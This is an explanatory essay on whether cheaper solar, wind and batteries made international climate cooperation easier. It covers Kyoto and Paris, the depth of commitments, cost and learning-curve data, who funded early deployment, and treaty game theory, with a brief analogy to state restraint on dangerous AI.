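# Falling solar, wind and battery costs and climate cooperation, with the implications for AI restraint

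## What would it mean for cheap clean energy to ease climate cooperation?

Climate cooperation is the effort by states to limit global warming by agreeing to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. It began in 1992 with the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and now works mainly through the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which states have made three rounds of pledges. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become far cheaper since 2010.

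Solar and wind power can substitute for fossil fuels, providing the same service without the same harm. A cheaper substitute reduces what a state gives up overall when it limits a harmful activity. States that give up less will presumably promise more. But a state may also build solar farms simply because they are cheap, in which case it would have built them without an agreement.

Cheap, safe AI might similarly make restraint easier, because a state that could get what it wants from a safe system would give up little by forgoing a dangerous one. But if cheap clean energy did little for climate cooperation, or itself resulted from cooperation, then waiting for safe AI to become cheap before seeking restraint is a worse plan than it looks.

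### Why emission cuts invite free riding

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from one country warms every country. Suppose each of thirty identical states can make a cut that costs it $10 billion and spares every state, itself included, $1 billion of damage. If all thirty act, each spends $10 billion and avoids $30 billion of damage. But a state that sits out while the other twenty-nine act avoids $29 billion of damage and spends nothing, and a state that acts alone spends $10 billion to avoid $1 billion. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing the cost of one's own, and in this example it leaves a state $9 billion better off whatever the others do.

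No world government exists to stop states from free-riding on each other's emissions cuts. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) distinguishes between states that decline to join an agreement and states that join but don't do what they promised. Breaking a promise can be more tempting than staying out, because the other members will keep their promises until they notice. The problem gets worse over time, because a state that emits more today leaves more greenhouse gas in the air, which pushes other states to make deeper cuts later. A state that delays investing in clean technology can shift work onto others in the same way.

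Some political scientists doubt that this is what has held climate policy back. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), Jessica Green of the University of Toronto argued that the main obstacle is domestic opposition from companies that stand to lose from climate policy. On her view, states hesitate much more because of their own coal and oil industries than because they fear other states will cheat.

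### From negotiated targets to national pledges

The 1992 convention gave developed countries only a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set legally binding limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012 but placed no new commitments on developing countries (Bodansky 2021, *Paris Agreement*).

Kyoto also had a penalty. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the following period, with a further 30% deducted from its allowance. According to the UNFCCC, it also had to submit a plan for getting back on course, and it could not transfer allowances under emissions trading until the enforcement body reinstated it. The deduction was a weak threat because a state could decline to join the period in which it applied. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* concludes that the enforcement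 body had no real power of sanction or coercion, and Canada's case supports this. Its government calculated that meeting the target would mean buying about C$14 billion of reductions from other countries, as Poplawski-Stephens reports, and it chose to leave. Canada gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, with effect a year later, according to the notes to the UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*, which also record that Japan had announced in December 2010 that it did not intend to take on obligations for the second period.

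By then governments had already tried a looser arrangement. The 2009 Copenhagen accord was a political agreement, not a treaty, and each state announced its own pledge under it. Bodansky notes that some pledges were so vague that nobody could tell what the state was promising to do.

The Paris Agreement is a compromise between these two models. It is a treaty, but each party writes its own target, the nationally determined contribution or NDC. Under Article 4, every party must communicate a new NDC every five years, and each one "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Parties report on their progress, and technical experts and other governments review the reports. A global stocktake, first held in 2023 and due every five years, measures collective progress and informs the next round of NDCs. A committee oversees compliance, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".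 A party has no legal duty to achieve its NDC and faces no penalty for missing it.

This design attracted nearly every state, and more than 180 had submitted intended contributions by the time the Paris conference opened. Bodansky adds that the first round of NDCs did not put the world on a path to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

The freedom to choose a target has some legal limits. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that each party's NDC must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that all the NDCs together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. Parties must also make their best efforts to carry out their pledges, so a government breaches its obligations if it never tries, but not if it tries hard and falls short. The Paris committee cannot punish a government in either case.

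Shortly before the Paris conference, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of arrangement in a laboratory game, described by Inside Climate News. Players could avert a "catastrophe" by putting enough poker chips into a common pot, though they knew only roughly how many it would take. They agreed on a collective goal and pledged individual contributions. When the players could review one another's pledges, as governments do under Paris, they set a higher goal and promised more. But they mostly gave less than they had promised, and barely more than players gave without the review. This suggests that bolder pledges shouldn't be taken as evidence of bolder action. The game is less informative about cheap solar power, because the cost of contributing never changed and nothing in the game represented a substitute for fossil fuels. Nathaniel Keohane, president of the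 Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a think tank, was more hopeful in the same article, saying that governments were only then starting the cycle of setting targets, reporting on them and having to live up to them.

### Depth, and why compliance can mislead

When states write their own targets, a record of meeting them is hard to interpret. Political scientists debated the same problem for treaties in general two decades before the Paris Agreement. One group observed that states nearly always comply with their treaties, with hardly any enforcement. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that the remaining lapses come from unclear wording, weak administrations or unforeseen economic and social change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this reasoning ignores how states choose which treaties to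 make.

In their analogy, a school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by three quarters. She hears few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

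The depth of cooperation is how far a state goes beyond what it would have done with no agreement. Suppose a state's old coal plants are about to close, so its emissions will fall by 10% over the decade whatever anyone agrees. If it pledges a 10% cut and later reports full compliance, the depth of its pledge is zero. Suppose its neighbour, which was heading for no cut at all, pledges 20% and manages 12%. The neighbour has broken its pledge, but it is the only one of the two that cut emissions by more than it would have without an agreement.

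If solar power becomes cheap, the first state's utilities close more coal plants to save money, putting its emissions on course to fall by 25%. When the state raises its pledge to 25%, its ambition as measured by the pledge more than doubles, but the depth is still zero. This is the main reason why a series of tougher NDCs cannot show by itself that cheap clean energy has eased cooperation.

Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. As the agreed reduction grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment. A 5% reduction holds if a country that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a reduction of more than about 37%. These figures depend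 on the payoffs they assumed, but by the same reasoning Paris should attract shallow pledges because it punishes nobody. Another way to support a deeper treaty, which the tariff example leaves out, is to make cheating less attractive. Harstad argues that renewable energy reduces the temptation to emit because a state that has it can consume energy without burning fuel.

The baseline is the weakest part of any measure of depth, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggested using the situation at signature or the trend before it, and admitted that both are crude. They faced this problem with the arms treaties from the end of the cold war, which made large cuts with little provision for enforcement. Those cuts look deep compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but that was no longer a sensible baseline once the Soviet Union had ceased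 to exist. A collapse in solar panel prices causes the same problem, because it changes the baseline after the parties have signed.

The dispute over the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phased out CFCs, refrigerants and industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how much the choice of baseline can affect whether a treaty seems to have caused cuts. Downs and colleagues judged the protocol shallow. Most of the reductions came before ratification, and they cited economists who had concluded that the treaty merely codified cuts that producers were ready to make voluntarily. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that companies had almost nothing to show at an event on alternatives held just before the signing, and that once the treaty existed they found they could do more than they had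 expected. This is one participant's recollection, and Andersen has devoted his career to the protocol. DuPont, the leading American producer, had also researched replacements beforehand. Still, both accounts could be true. Companies could have started cutting after the signature and before ratification, in which case the treaty did cause the cuts, but an analyst who counts from ratification would miss that effect.

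### Three accounts of the same decade

The same puzzle arises on a larger scale under the Paris Agreement. Clean energy became cheap, states built a great deal of it, and they made new pledges. At least three explanations fit those facts.

On one account, cheap substitutes deepened cooperation. Barrett's remarks about India show how this could work. Not long before signing the Paris Agreement, India announced plans to double its coal production. Barrett thinks other states should have offered India a cleaner source of the same energy and paid the difference in cost, with a penalty if it refused. As solar power gets cheaper, that difference shrinks, and a state needs less payment or pressure before it will accept a real limit. If this account is right, prices fell first, then states pledged more than their existing trends would have delivered, and then they built what they needed to meet those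 pledges. States should also have pledged more when others did. A state that leaves the agreement should build less than similar states that stay, because the agreement was responsible for part of its effort. The remaining members may also do less, because they are less sure that others will contribute.

The rival account is unilateral deployment, in which states built clean energy for domestic reasons, whatever other states did, and made pledges afterward. Here too prices fall first, but construction comes next, and governments then record the existing trend in their next NDC. Pledges should therefore be close to independent forecasts, or below them, and be firmest in sectors where the substitute is already cheap. A state that leaves the agreement should keep building much as before, and other states should hardly react. If construction does slow after an exit, that is only weak evidence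 that the agreement had been supporting it, because a government that quits may well dislike clean energy on other grounds and may cut subsidies for it in the same year. That change in domestic policy could account for the whole slowdown.

Causation may also have run the other way, with cooperation helping to make the substitutes cheap. In Andersen's account of the Montreal Protocol, governments committed themselves, companies saw that a market was coming, and the alternatives appeared. If the same happened with clean energy, the commitments should predate the steepest price falls, and research funding or guaranteed purchases should be traceable to them. Article 10 of the Paris Agreement does call for cooperation on technology, but prices were falling before 2015, so the earlier falls would have to be traced to Kyoto or to arrangements among fewer states. On this account, a large economy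 that left early would have shrunk the market for expensive panels and slowed the fall in price for everyone, whereas one that leaves late can still buy cheap panels and will probably keep installing them.

Unilateral deployment predicts that too, so a late departure can't show which account is right. For that, we need to know who paid for clean energy while it was expensive, and why. Both accounts may be true, one after the other. If treaty targets led a few states to buy costly early panels, and others later bought cheap ones regardless of the treaty, the later pledges would be shallow, but cooperation would still deserve part of the credit for the cuts.

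## How far did solar, wind and battery costs fall, and who paid for it?

Electricity from a new solar farm cost a world average of about $410 per megawatt hour (MWh) in 2010 and $44 in 2025. A European household uses one MWh in three or four months. The cost figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy and collects cost data from individual projects. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that costs have fallen since 2010 by 89% for solar, 71% for onshore wind and 63% for offshore wind. Onshore wind now costs $33 per MWh and offshore wind $78.

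The cost of grid-scale battery systems fell even further, by 93%, from $2,571 per kilowatt hour of storage in 2010 to $192 in 2024, according to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2025), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2024*. In 2025 the cost fell by almost 30%, to about $140.

Solar power has stopped getting cheaper for now. Developers paid 6% less to build a solar farm in 2025 than in 2024, but they paid more for capital and got slightly less output from each panel, so electricity still cost $44 per megawatt-hour. Building costs have fallen 88% since 2010, and IRENA expects them to fall by about 40% over the next decade.

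The averages mostly reflect China, which installed close to two thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025 and three quarters of its new wind. Excluding China, the averages were $55 per MWh for solar and $51 for onshore wind. IRENA also reports that more than 90% of new large renewable projects produced power at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Developers seldom build renewable projects that would cost more than the fossil-fuel alternative, so we can learn little from this figure about places where nobody built. The comparison also covers only new plants, but a state considering closing an old coal plant has already paid to build it.

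### What LCOE leaves out

These prices are levelised costs of electricity, or LCOE. To calculate one, an analyst adds up everything a plant will cost over its life, adds up all the electricity it will generate, and divides the first total by the second. Both totals give less weight to later years:

LCOE = Σ [cost in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ Σ [output in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here r is the cost of capital, the annual return that lenders and shareholders demand. It is unusually important for a solar farm, which burns no fuel, so its owner spends nearly all the money before selling any power. For example, a plant might cost $667 per kilowatt to build, the world average in 2025, and run at 16% of its capacity for 25 years. Repaying the construction cost then adds about $27 to the cost of each MWh if capital costs 3% a year, and $52 if it costs 10%.

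The cost of capital does vary this much. Dardour and colleagues estimate it at about 3% after inflation in the United States and Australia and more than 10% in the riskiest economies. They attribute 56% of the variation to national conditions, such as interest rates and the risk that a government defaults, and 24% to the choice of technology. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the cost of solar power ranges from $35 per MWh in India to $95 in Central America and the Caribbean. High financing costs may explain part of that gap. A rich government that wants a poorer country to give up coal may therefore achieve more by guaranteeing that country's loans than by waiting for cheaper panels.

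LCOE also treats a megawatt-hour at noon as equal to one at midnight. A solar farm sells nothing after dark, and where many farms sell at noon, the midday price drops, sometimes below zero. A substitute for coal has to provide the same service, including power at night.

IRENA's *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) estimates the cost of solar power delivered at the same output in every hour of the year. The model adds batteries and extra generating capacity until a solar farm can supply 95% of that output. At good sites, the resulting power cost between $54 and $82 per MWh in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. At a site near Las Vegas, ordinary solar power cost $43 per MWh and the round-the-clock version $113, because financing, grid connections and permits are expensive in the United States.

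In China, power from a new coal plant costs $70 to $85 per MWh, so round-the-clock solar at a good site can cost less. Power from existing coal plants typically costs $50 to $65, which is much harder for solar to undercut.

Even then, the solar farm fails to supply 5% of the electricity, equal to about 18 days of demand a year. The shortfalls cluster in long spells of poor weather, so somebody has to keep another source ready. The model also used only one year of weather for each site, which may have missed the worst spells. But no power system needs every plant to run steadily all year, and operators can share reserves across a grid. IRENA therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on the cost of coping with variable output. Both measures describe a single project, however, and neither covers the long-distance power lines needed to share reserves.

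### How costs fall with production

Researchers noticed in the 1930s that a product tends to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. The usual formula, the learning curve or experience curve, is:

C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is the total quantity ever produced, C is the cost of one more unit, and C₀ and Q₀ are the values at the start. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so a solar panel that starts at $4.00 per watt costs $3.20 after one doubling, $2.56 after two, $1.31 after five and $0.84 after seven.

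Global solar capacity grew 126-fold between 2000 and 2014, or about seven doublings. Over the same years, the price of solar modules, the finished panels, fell 86%, according to Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) figures reported in *Study addresses the connection between technology development and emissions-reduction policies* (Stauffer, 2016). A learning rate of 20% per doubling would have produced a 79% fall, so the formula was fairly accurate. The actual fall implies a rate nearer 25%. IRENA estimates learning rates of 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind, based on the whole cost of building a plant.

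The curve also helps explain why costs are now falling more slowly. Each doubling requires as much production as all the previous ones together. By the end of 2025 the world had 2,392 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and was adding a record 511 GW a year. At that pace the next doubling would take almost five years.

But the formula only describes a correlation. More production may lower costs, but lower costs also attract buyers, and research can lower costs even when production doesn't grow. Learning rates can therefore be misleading. IRENA puts solar's at 49% in Europe and 20% in India, but European installers surely didn't learn more than twice as fast as Indian ones. More likely, Europe already had a lot of solar capacity in 2010, so its capacity doubled few times while factories elsewhere made everyone's panels cheaper. A state that credits the whole fall in its costs to its own installations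 will overestimate what its subsidies achieved.

### What made panels and batteries cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to replace the correlation with an account of the causes. They split the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and expenses that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour, electricity and equipment. They then divided the total by the power that the working modules could generate. Their data include the following, with money in 2015 dollars:

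| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Price of silicon per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Thickness of silicon layer (thousandths of a mm) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of silicon that ends up in the panel | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Share of output free of faults | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output per year (megawatts) | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |

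If nothing else had changed, the gain in efficiency from 8% to 15.2% would have cut the cost per watt by 47%. Manufacturers also sliced silicon more thinly, wasted less of it and made fewer faulty panels. Together with the higher efficiency, these changes cut the silicon needed per watt by about 93% between 1980 and 2012. Because the effects multiply one another, measuring each one separately and adding them up would give a total larger than the actual fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues derived equations that divide the overlap among the causes, and they attributed almost 25% of the fall to efficiency, more than to any other technical change.

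They then asked what kind of effort had produced each improvement. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period. After 2001 economies of scale became almost as important, and the table shows why. In their model, a factory that makes twice as many modules spends about 17% less per module on labour, power and equipment. Factory growth cut these costs by about a third between 1980 and 2001, and much faster growth cut them by a further 63% between 2001 and 2012. Learning by doing, the improvements that workers and managers discover during routine production, contributed less.

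Governments can help cut the cost of solar power by funding laboratories, or by creating a market in which solar power is profitable to sell. Kavlak and colleagues conclude that market-building policies played a key role, because companies with growing sales funded their own research and built larger factories. Their estimates rely on limited data for 1980 and on a single source for the effect of factory size. Separating the effects of research and learning by doing also requires judgement, because both may contribute to a better production line.

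Their study covers only the module, but the rest of a solar farm got cheaper too. Modules and inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid, account for around 60% of the fall in the cost of building a solar farm between 2010 and 2024. Other equipment and installation account for another 30%, according to IRENA estimates in PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* (2026).

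Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik applied a similar method to lithium-ion batteries in 2021. They attributed more than half of the fall in cell costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research, mostly in chemistry and materials science, and the next largest share to economies of scale. Packing more charge into each cell was the largest technical gain and accounted for almost two fifths of the fall.

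### Who paid

No government or international body planned the sequence of spending that made solar power cheap. Trancik told Stauffer that the effort "was not coordinated" but came to resemble a relay race, with one country taking over as another slowed down. Japan and then Germany led solar installation. The United States led in wind, followed by Germany and then China.

Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The US space programme became an early customer because satellites needed power and their builders could accept almost any price. After the oil shock of 1973, the US and Japanese governments paid for research into solar power on the ground, mainly to reduce their dependence on imported oil. The US government also bought panels in batches to give manufacturers an early market. The Reagan administration cut the American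 solar programme in the 1980s, but Japan continued its own and from 1994 paid part of the cost of solar panels on private roofs. American and Japanese taxpayers thus paid much of the expense while panels still cost many times what an ordinary power company could afford.

Germany then created a far larger market. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity. This guaranteed price, known as a feed-in tariff, lasted twenty years, so a homeowner or farmer could borrow against a nearly certain income. The tariff for new installations fell each year, but panel prices fell faster for much of the period around 2010, and investors rushed in.

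German electricity customers paid the difference between the tariff and the market price through a surcharge on their bills. It peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt hour in 2017, which cost a household using 3,500 kilowatt hours about €240 that year before tax. By the mid-2010s, customers were paying more than €20 billion a year to support all forms of renewable power, with the largest share going to solar. Parliament exempted energy-intensive companies from most of the surcharge, so households and smaller firms paid more. The government abolished the surcharge in July 2022 and moved the cost to the federal budget, which will fund the contracts signed in 2010 until about 2030.

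Within Germany, the scheme rewarded people who owned roofs or land. Tenants paid the surcharge but rarely had anywhere to put a panel. German manufacturers did well for several years and then lost to Chinese competitors. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. People who bought panels later, in Germany and everywhere else, gained the most because they got the lower price without having paid for the early ones.

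China entered the industry mainly as an exporter. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained as a solar researcher in Australia, founded Suntech, one of the country's pioneering solar companies, in the city of Wuxi in 2001. Companies with ties to the city government supplied most of the starting capital, and Suntech sold most of its panels in Europe. Other Chinese cities competed for factories with cheap land, tax breaks and help in getting bank loans. US trade authorities concluded in 2012 that these subsidies were unfair and imposed duties on Chinese cells. Germany's tariff guaranteed buyers and China's subsidies helped manufacturers expand to supply them, so it is difficult to say how much of the fall in prices each caused.

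Chinese investors and lenders bore some of the cost. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, and investors and lenders have since borne costs again on a larger scale. Module prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to the factories that Chinese companies had built. Supply exceeded demand by so much that manufacturers sold at close to the cost of production. Part of the price fall therefore came from sellers giving up their profits, and that part may reverse. China scrapped a tax rebate on some solar exports in April 2026 and is trying to shrink the industry. China still has more than 90% of the world's capacity to make solar equipment, so what other countries pay to give up coal now depends partly on Chinese industrial policy.

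Battery development had different backers. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for video cameras, and buyers of laptops and mobile phones later paid for much larger factories. They wanted lighter devices, and most probably never thought about the climate. Electric cars became the main source of growth in the 2010s, with subsidies from China, the United States and several European governments. California had adopted a rule in 1990 requiring car companies to start selling zero-emission vehicles, chiefly to reduce smog. By the time power companies wanted batteries in large numbers, phone and car buyers had paid for most of the development.

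### Did any treaty cause this spending?

Climate treaties came too late to explain the early falls in cost. Solar module costs fell by almost seven-eighths between 1980 and 2001, then by almost three-quarters between 2001 and 2012. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, and its first limits applied from 2008. Japan's rooftop solar subsidy came after the 1992 climate convention, but the country's solar programme was by then twenty years old and had started in response to expensive oil.

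Germany's feed-in tariff is a harder case, because parliament passed it after governments had negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. The law's opening section lists climate protection as a purpose and refers to European and German goals of doubling the share of renewable energy by 2010. German politicians had also spent a decade promoting climate agreements, and might have struggled to defend such a generous price without them.

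But solar power was a very expensive way to meet a Kyoto target. In 2000 the tariff exceeded the wholesale price of electricity by about 48 cents per kilowatt hour. If each kilowatt hour replaced one from coal, which releases about a kilogram of carbon dioxide, Germany was paying nearly €500 to avoid a tonne of emissions. Later in the decade, states could buy credits towards their Kyoto targets for roughly €10 to €20 a tonne. Germany was also already well on the way to its target, largely because much of East Germany's heavy industry had closed after reunification. A government interested only in compliance would have bought credits instead of subsidising solar power.

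Domestic motives explain the choice better. Germany's Social Democrats and Greens, who governed together from 1998, agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. The two parties needed something to replace it, and many of their supporters had campaigned for renewable energy since the Chernobyl accident of 1986. They also hoped to build an export industry. Opposition to nuclear power cannot count as cooperation on climate change, since solar power that replaces nuclear power prevents almost no emissions. Germany had also introduced its first feed-in law in 1991, before the climate convention existed.

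The case that international cooperation created demand for renewables is stronger for European Union targets than for Kyoto. In 2001 the EU gave each member a non-binding goal for renewable electricity, and in 2009 it set binding national targets so that members together would get 20% of their energy from renewable sources by 2020. The European Commission could take a member that fell behind to court. European countries were also the main buyers of solar panels in the years around 2010, when manufacturers were building very large factories. Some of that demand probably came from the targets, and hence from cooperation, though among a few neighbours with a court to enforce their agreement. Even so, the targets didn't stop Spain from cutting payments to solar farms, including ones already in operation, when the cost became unpopular during the financial crisis, only a year or so after its target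 had become binding.

Kyoto also had an offset market, the Clean Development Mechanism. A company could build a clean project in a developing country, earn credits for the emissions it avoided, and sell them to a buyer with a Kyoto target. Suppose a project avoided one tonne of emissions per MWh and sold the credit for $15. The $15 would have covered about 4% of the cost of a MWh of solar power in 2010, and 13% for onshore wind. Credits could therefore make a promising wind farm profitable but do almost nothing for solar.

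Many Chinese wind developers earned offset credits, but they may have built the same wind farms anyway. In 2009 the UN board that ran the scheme rejected several of their projects because it suspected China had lowered domestic support to make them eligible. Credit prices collapsed after 2011. The offset market may have helped China's wind industry through its early growth, but it cannot explain much of the fall in solar or battery costs.

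The United States and China were among the countries that did most to make clean energy cheap, but neither had a binding Kyoto target. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China counted as a developing country. Kyoto may still have indirectly increased demand for Chinese solar panels, since many of the buyers were in European countries with emission limits. But as the German case shows, those limits were seldom the main reason for buying panels.

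The first pledges under the Paris Agreement were too modest to explain most of the growth in solar power after 2015. According to Stauffer, Trancik's team at MIT estimated that the pledges would require 858 GW of solar capacity by 2030, in a scenario that leaned fairly heavily on renewables. The world had almost three times that much by the end of 2025. Governments may have built more than they had pledged because they expected to tighten their pledges later.

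There is better evidence that falling costs influenced the treaty. Before the Paris conference, Trancik presented her team's findings at the White House. The team had calculated that if states met their pledges, solar power would become about 50% cheaper by 2030, so the same money would buy 40% more capacity. American negotiators then used the report to argue for what became the agreement's five-year cycle of stronger pledges.

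## How does a cheaper substitute change the incentive to cooperate?

Economists study climate treaties as games in which each state weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the benefit. A simple game with ten identical states can show when cheaper clean energy changes a state's decision. Each state can cut one tonne of emissions per round, and each tonne cut spares every state $10 of damage (b). The state that makes the cut pays c, the extra cost of using the substitute instead of the fossil fuel.

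Each tonne cut is therefore worth $100 to the ten states together, but the state that pays for it gets only $10 of that. If c is above $100, the cut costs more than it is worth to all ten states combined, and no sensible treaty would require it. If c is below $10, each state makes the cut for its own benefit. Cooperation is needed only when c is between $10 and $100. At a cost of $60, a state that cuts a tonne loses $50 whatever the others do, yet each state gains $40 if all ten cut.

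These amounts are realistic. In *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, Barrett (2009) collected estimates of the carbon price at which clean energy could compete with fossil fuels, including about $27 a tonne for nuclear power in the United States, $35 for solar plants in Botswana that use mirrors to concentrate heat, and $93 for wind power with hydrogen storage. Estimates of the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from $7 to $85, and any one state would suffer only part of that. So in 2009, most large clean energy projects cost the state that built them more than the climate benefit it would receive.

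The cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, c, is now much lower, but it depends on what the clean energy replaces. Suppose round-the-clock solar power costs $70 per megawatt-hour at a good Chinese site and power from an existing coal plant costs $55. Coal power releases about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so c is $15 per tonne, and the state still needs a reason beyond its own climate damage to close the plant. If the alternative is a new coal plant whose power would cost $75 per megawatt-hour, c is minus $5, and the state would choose solar power even if it didn't care about the climate.

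Many states have other reasons to cut, such as cleaner air or lower fuel imports. If these are worth $a per tonne to the state that cuts, it will act alone whenever c is below a + b. With a at $15, the lower line rises from $10 to $25 and the upper line from $100 to $115, so a state will make a cut costing $20 per tonne without cooperation. A government that values clean air at $15 per tonne will therefore make the same cuts as one that can cut for $15 per tonne less because solar is cheaper. The value of a can also be negative, for instance if closing a coal mine would make the government lose an election.

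### Keeping a promise round after round

If the game is played once and c is $60, every state breaks its promise to cut. Repetition can change this because a state that cheats today may lose the others' cuts tomorrow. Suppose the ten states agree to cut in every round, and that if one fails to, all of them stop for good. A state that keeps its promise gains $100 − c in every round. A state that cheats gains $90 once, from the other nine states' cuts, and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good if:

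δ ≥ (c − b) ÷ 9b

Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received in the next round. When a cut costs $60, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.56. When it costs $20, δ need only be 0.11, so even a government that cares very little about the future would keep its word. A cheaper substitute therefore makes cooperation easier until a cut costs less than $10, when no government wants to cheat and the agreement is no longer needed.

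The depth of cooperation changes abruptly at that point. If cuts cost $11 and the agreement holds, it is responsible for all ten tonnes, but if they cost $9, it is responsible for none, even though emissions are the same. Real economies have thousands of possible cuts at different costs, so national statistics would not show such a jump. As clean energy gets cheaper, a treaty adds only the cuts that are still too expensive for countries to make without one.

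If each round lasts five years, like the pledges under the Paris Agreement, and a government discounts the future at 5% a year, its discount factor δ is 0.78. That is well above 0.56 and would be enough to support cuts costing $80. But the threat to stop cutting for good is hard to believe, because all ten states would gain by forgiving a state that cheated and starting again.

If the states instead suspend cuts for only one round, the punishment doesn't deter cheating when cuts cost $60, because a cheater gains $50 immediately and loses $40 in the next round. When cuts cost $20, it gains $10 and loses $80. Harstad also gives a condition for cooperation when cheating may go unnoticed. For the ten states, with permanent punishment and a discount factor of 0.8, the chance of detection must be at least 31% when cuts cost $60, but only 3% when they cost $20. Cheap substitutes therefore help most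 where monitoring is poor and punishment is mild, as under the Paris Agreement.

### Why cheap cuts can shrink a treaty

So far all ten states have been members and have chosen only whether to comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett also let each state choose whether to join. He looked for self-enforcing treaties, which each member prefers to join and keep even though no authority can compel it. He found that many states join such a treaty mainly when full cooperation would achieve little more than acting separately, and that most stay out when it would achieve a lot more.

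*Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) includes a game with almost the same arithmetic as the ten-state game. The technology is a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air at a constant cost per tonne. States first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

A group of k members gains k × $10 from each tonne, so it makes the cuts only if that is at least c. The treaty is stable when it has just enough members to pass this test. If any of them left, the rest would stop cutting and the state that left would lose the benefit. If another state joined, it would pay c and receive only $10 more than before. The ten-state game then has these outcomes:

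| Cost of a cut | Members | Tonnes cut | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 10 | 10 | $5 | – | $50 | $50 |
| $75 | 8 | 8 | $5 | $80 | $200 | $250 |
| $55 | 6 | 6 | $5 | $60 | $270 | $450 |
| $35 | 4 | 4 | $5 | $40 | $260 | $650 |
| $15 | 2 | 2 | $5 | $20 | $170 | $850 |
| $5 | No treaty needed | 10 | – | – | $950 | $950 |

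As the cost falls from $95 to $15, the treaty shrinks from ten members to two, and total cuts fall with it. The treaty achieves the full possible gain from cooperation at $95, though that gain is only $50, and a fifth of the possible gain at $15. Barrett found the same pattern in simulations with a hundred countries. When removing a tonne cost 79.5 times what one country gained from it, eighty countries joined and obtained 80% of the possible benefit. When it cost 19.5 times that gain, twenty joined and obtained 20%.

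Lower costs made cooperation easier in the repeated game but not necessarily in Barrett's, because states expect different responses when one of them defects or leaves. In the repeated game everyone stops cutting, while in Barrett's game the remaining members continue if the cuts still benefit them as a group. When a cut costs $15, any two states gain by cutting together, so a third can leave without fearing that they will stop. Cheap substitutes make a promise to cut less expensive to keep, but they also make the threat to stop cutting less believable. Whether the treaty grows or shrinks depends on whether states can commit to a punishment that hurts them too.

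A constant cost per tonne is a strong assumption, because a state normally starts with its easiest cuts. Suppose instead that cutting q tonnes costs $5 × q², so each further tonne costs more than the last. A state acting alone cuts one tonne. In a treaty with three members, each cuts three tonnes because it takes account of the benefit to all three. Each member gains $115, the same as it would gain by leaving. A fourth member would gain $140 by staying and $155 by leaving, so it would leave. The treaty raises total cuts from 10 tonnes to 16, while full cooperation would produce 100.

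If a cheaper substitute halves the cost of cutting each tonne of emissions, each state cuts twice as much, whether or not it belongs to the treaty. The treaty still has three members, because the gain from leaving doubles along with the gain from staying. In this version of the model, a lower cost reduces emissions without making any state more willing to join. The number three depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves, but Barrett argues that treaties improve little on separate action under a wider range of assumptions.

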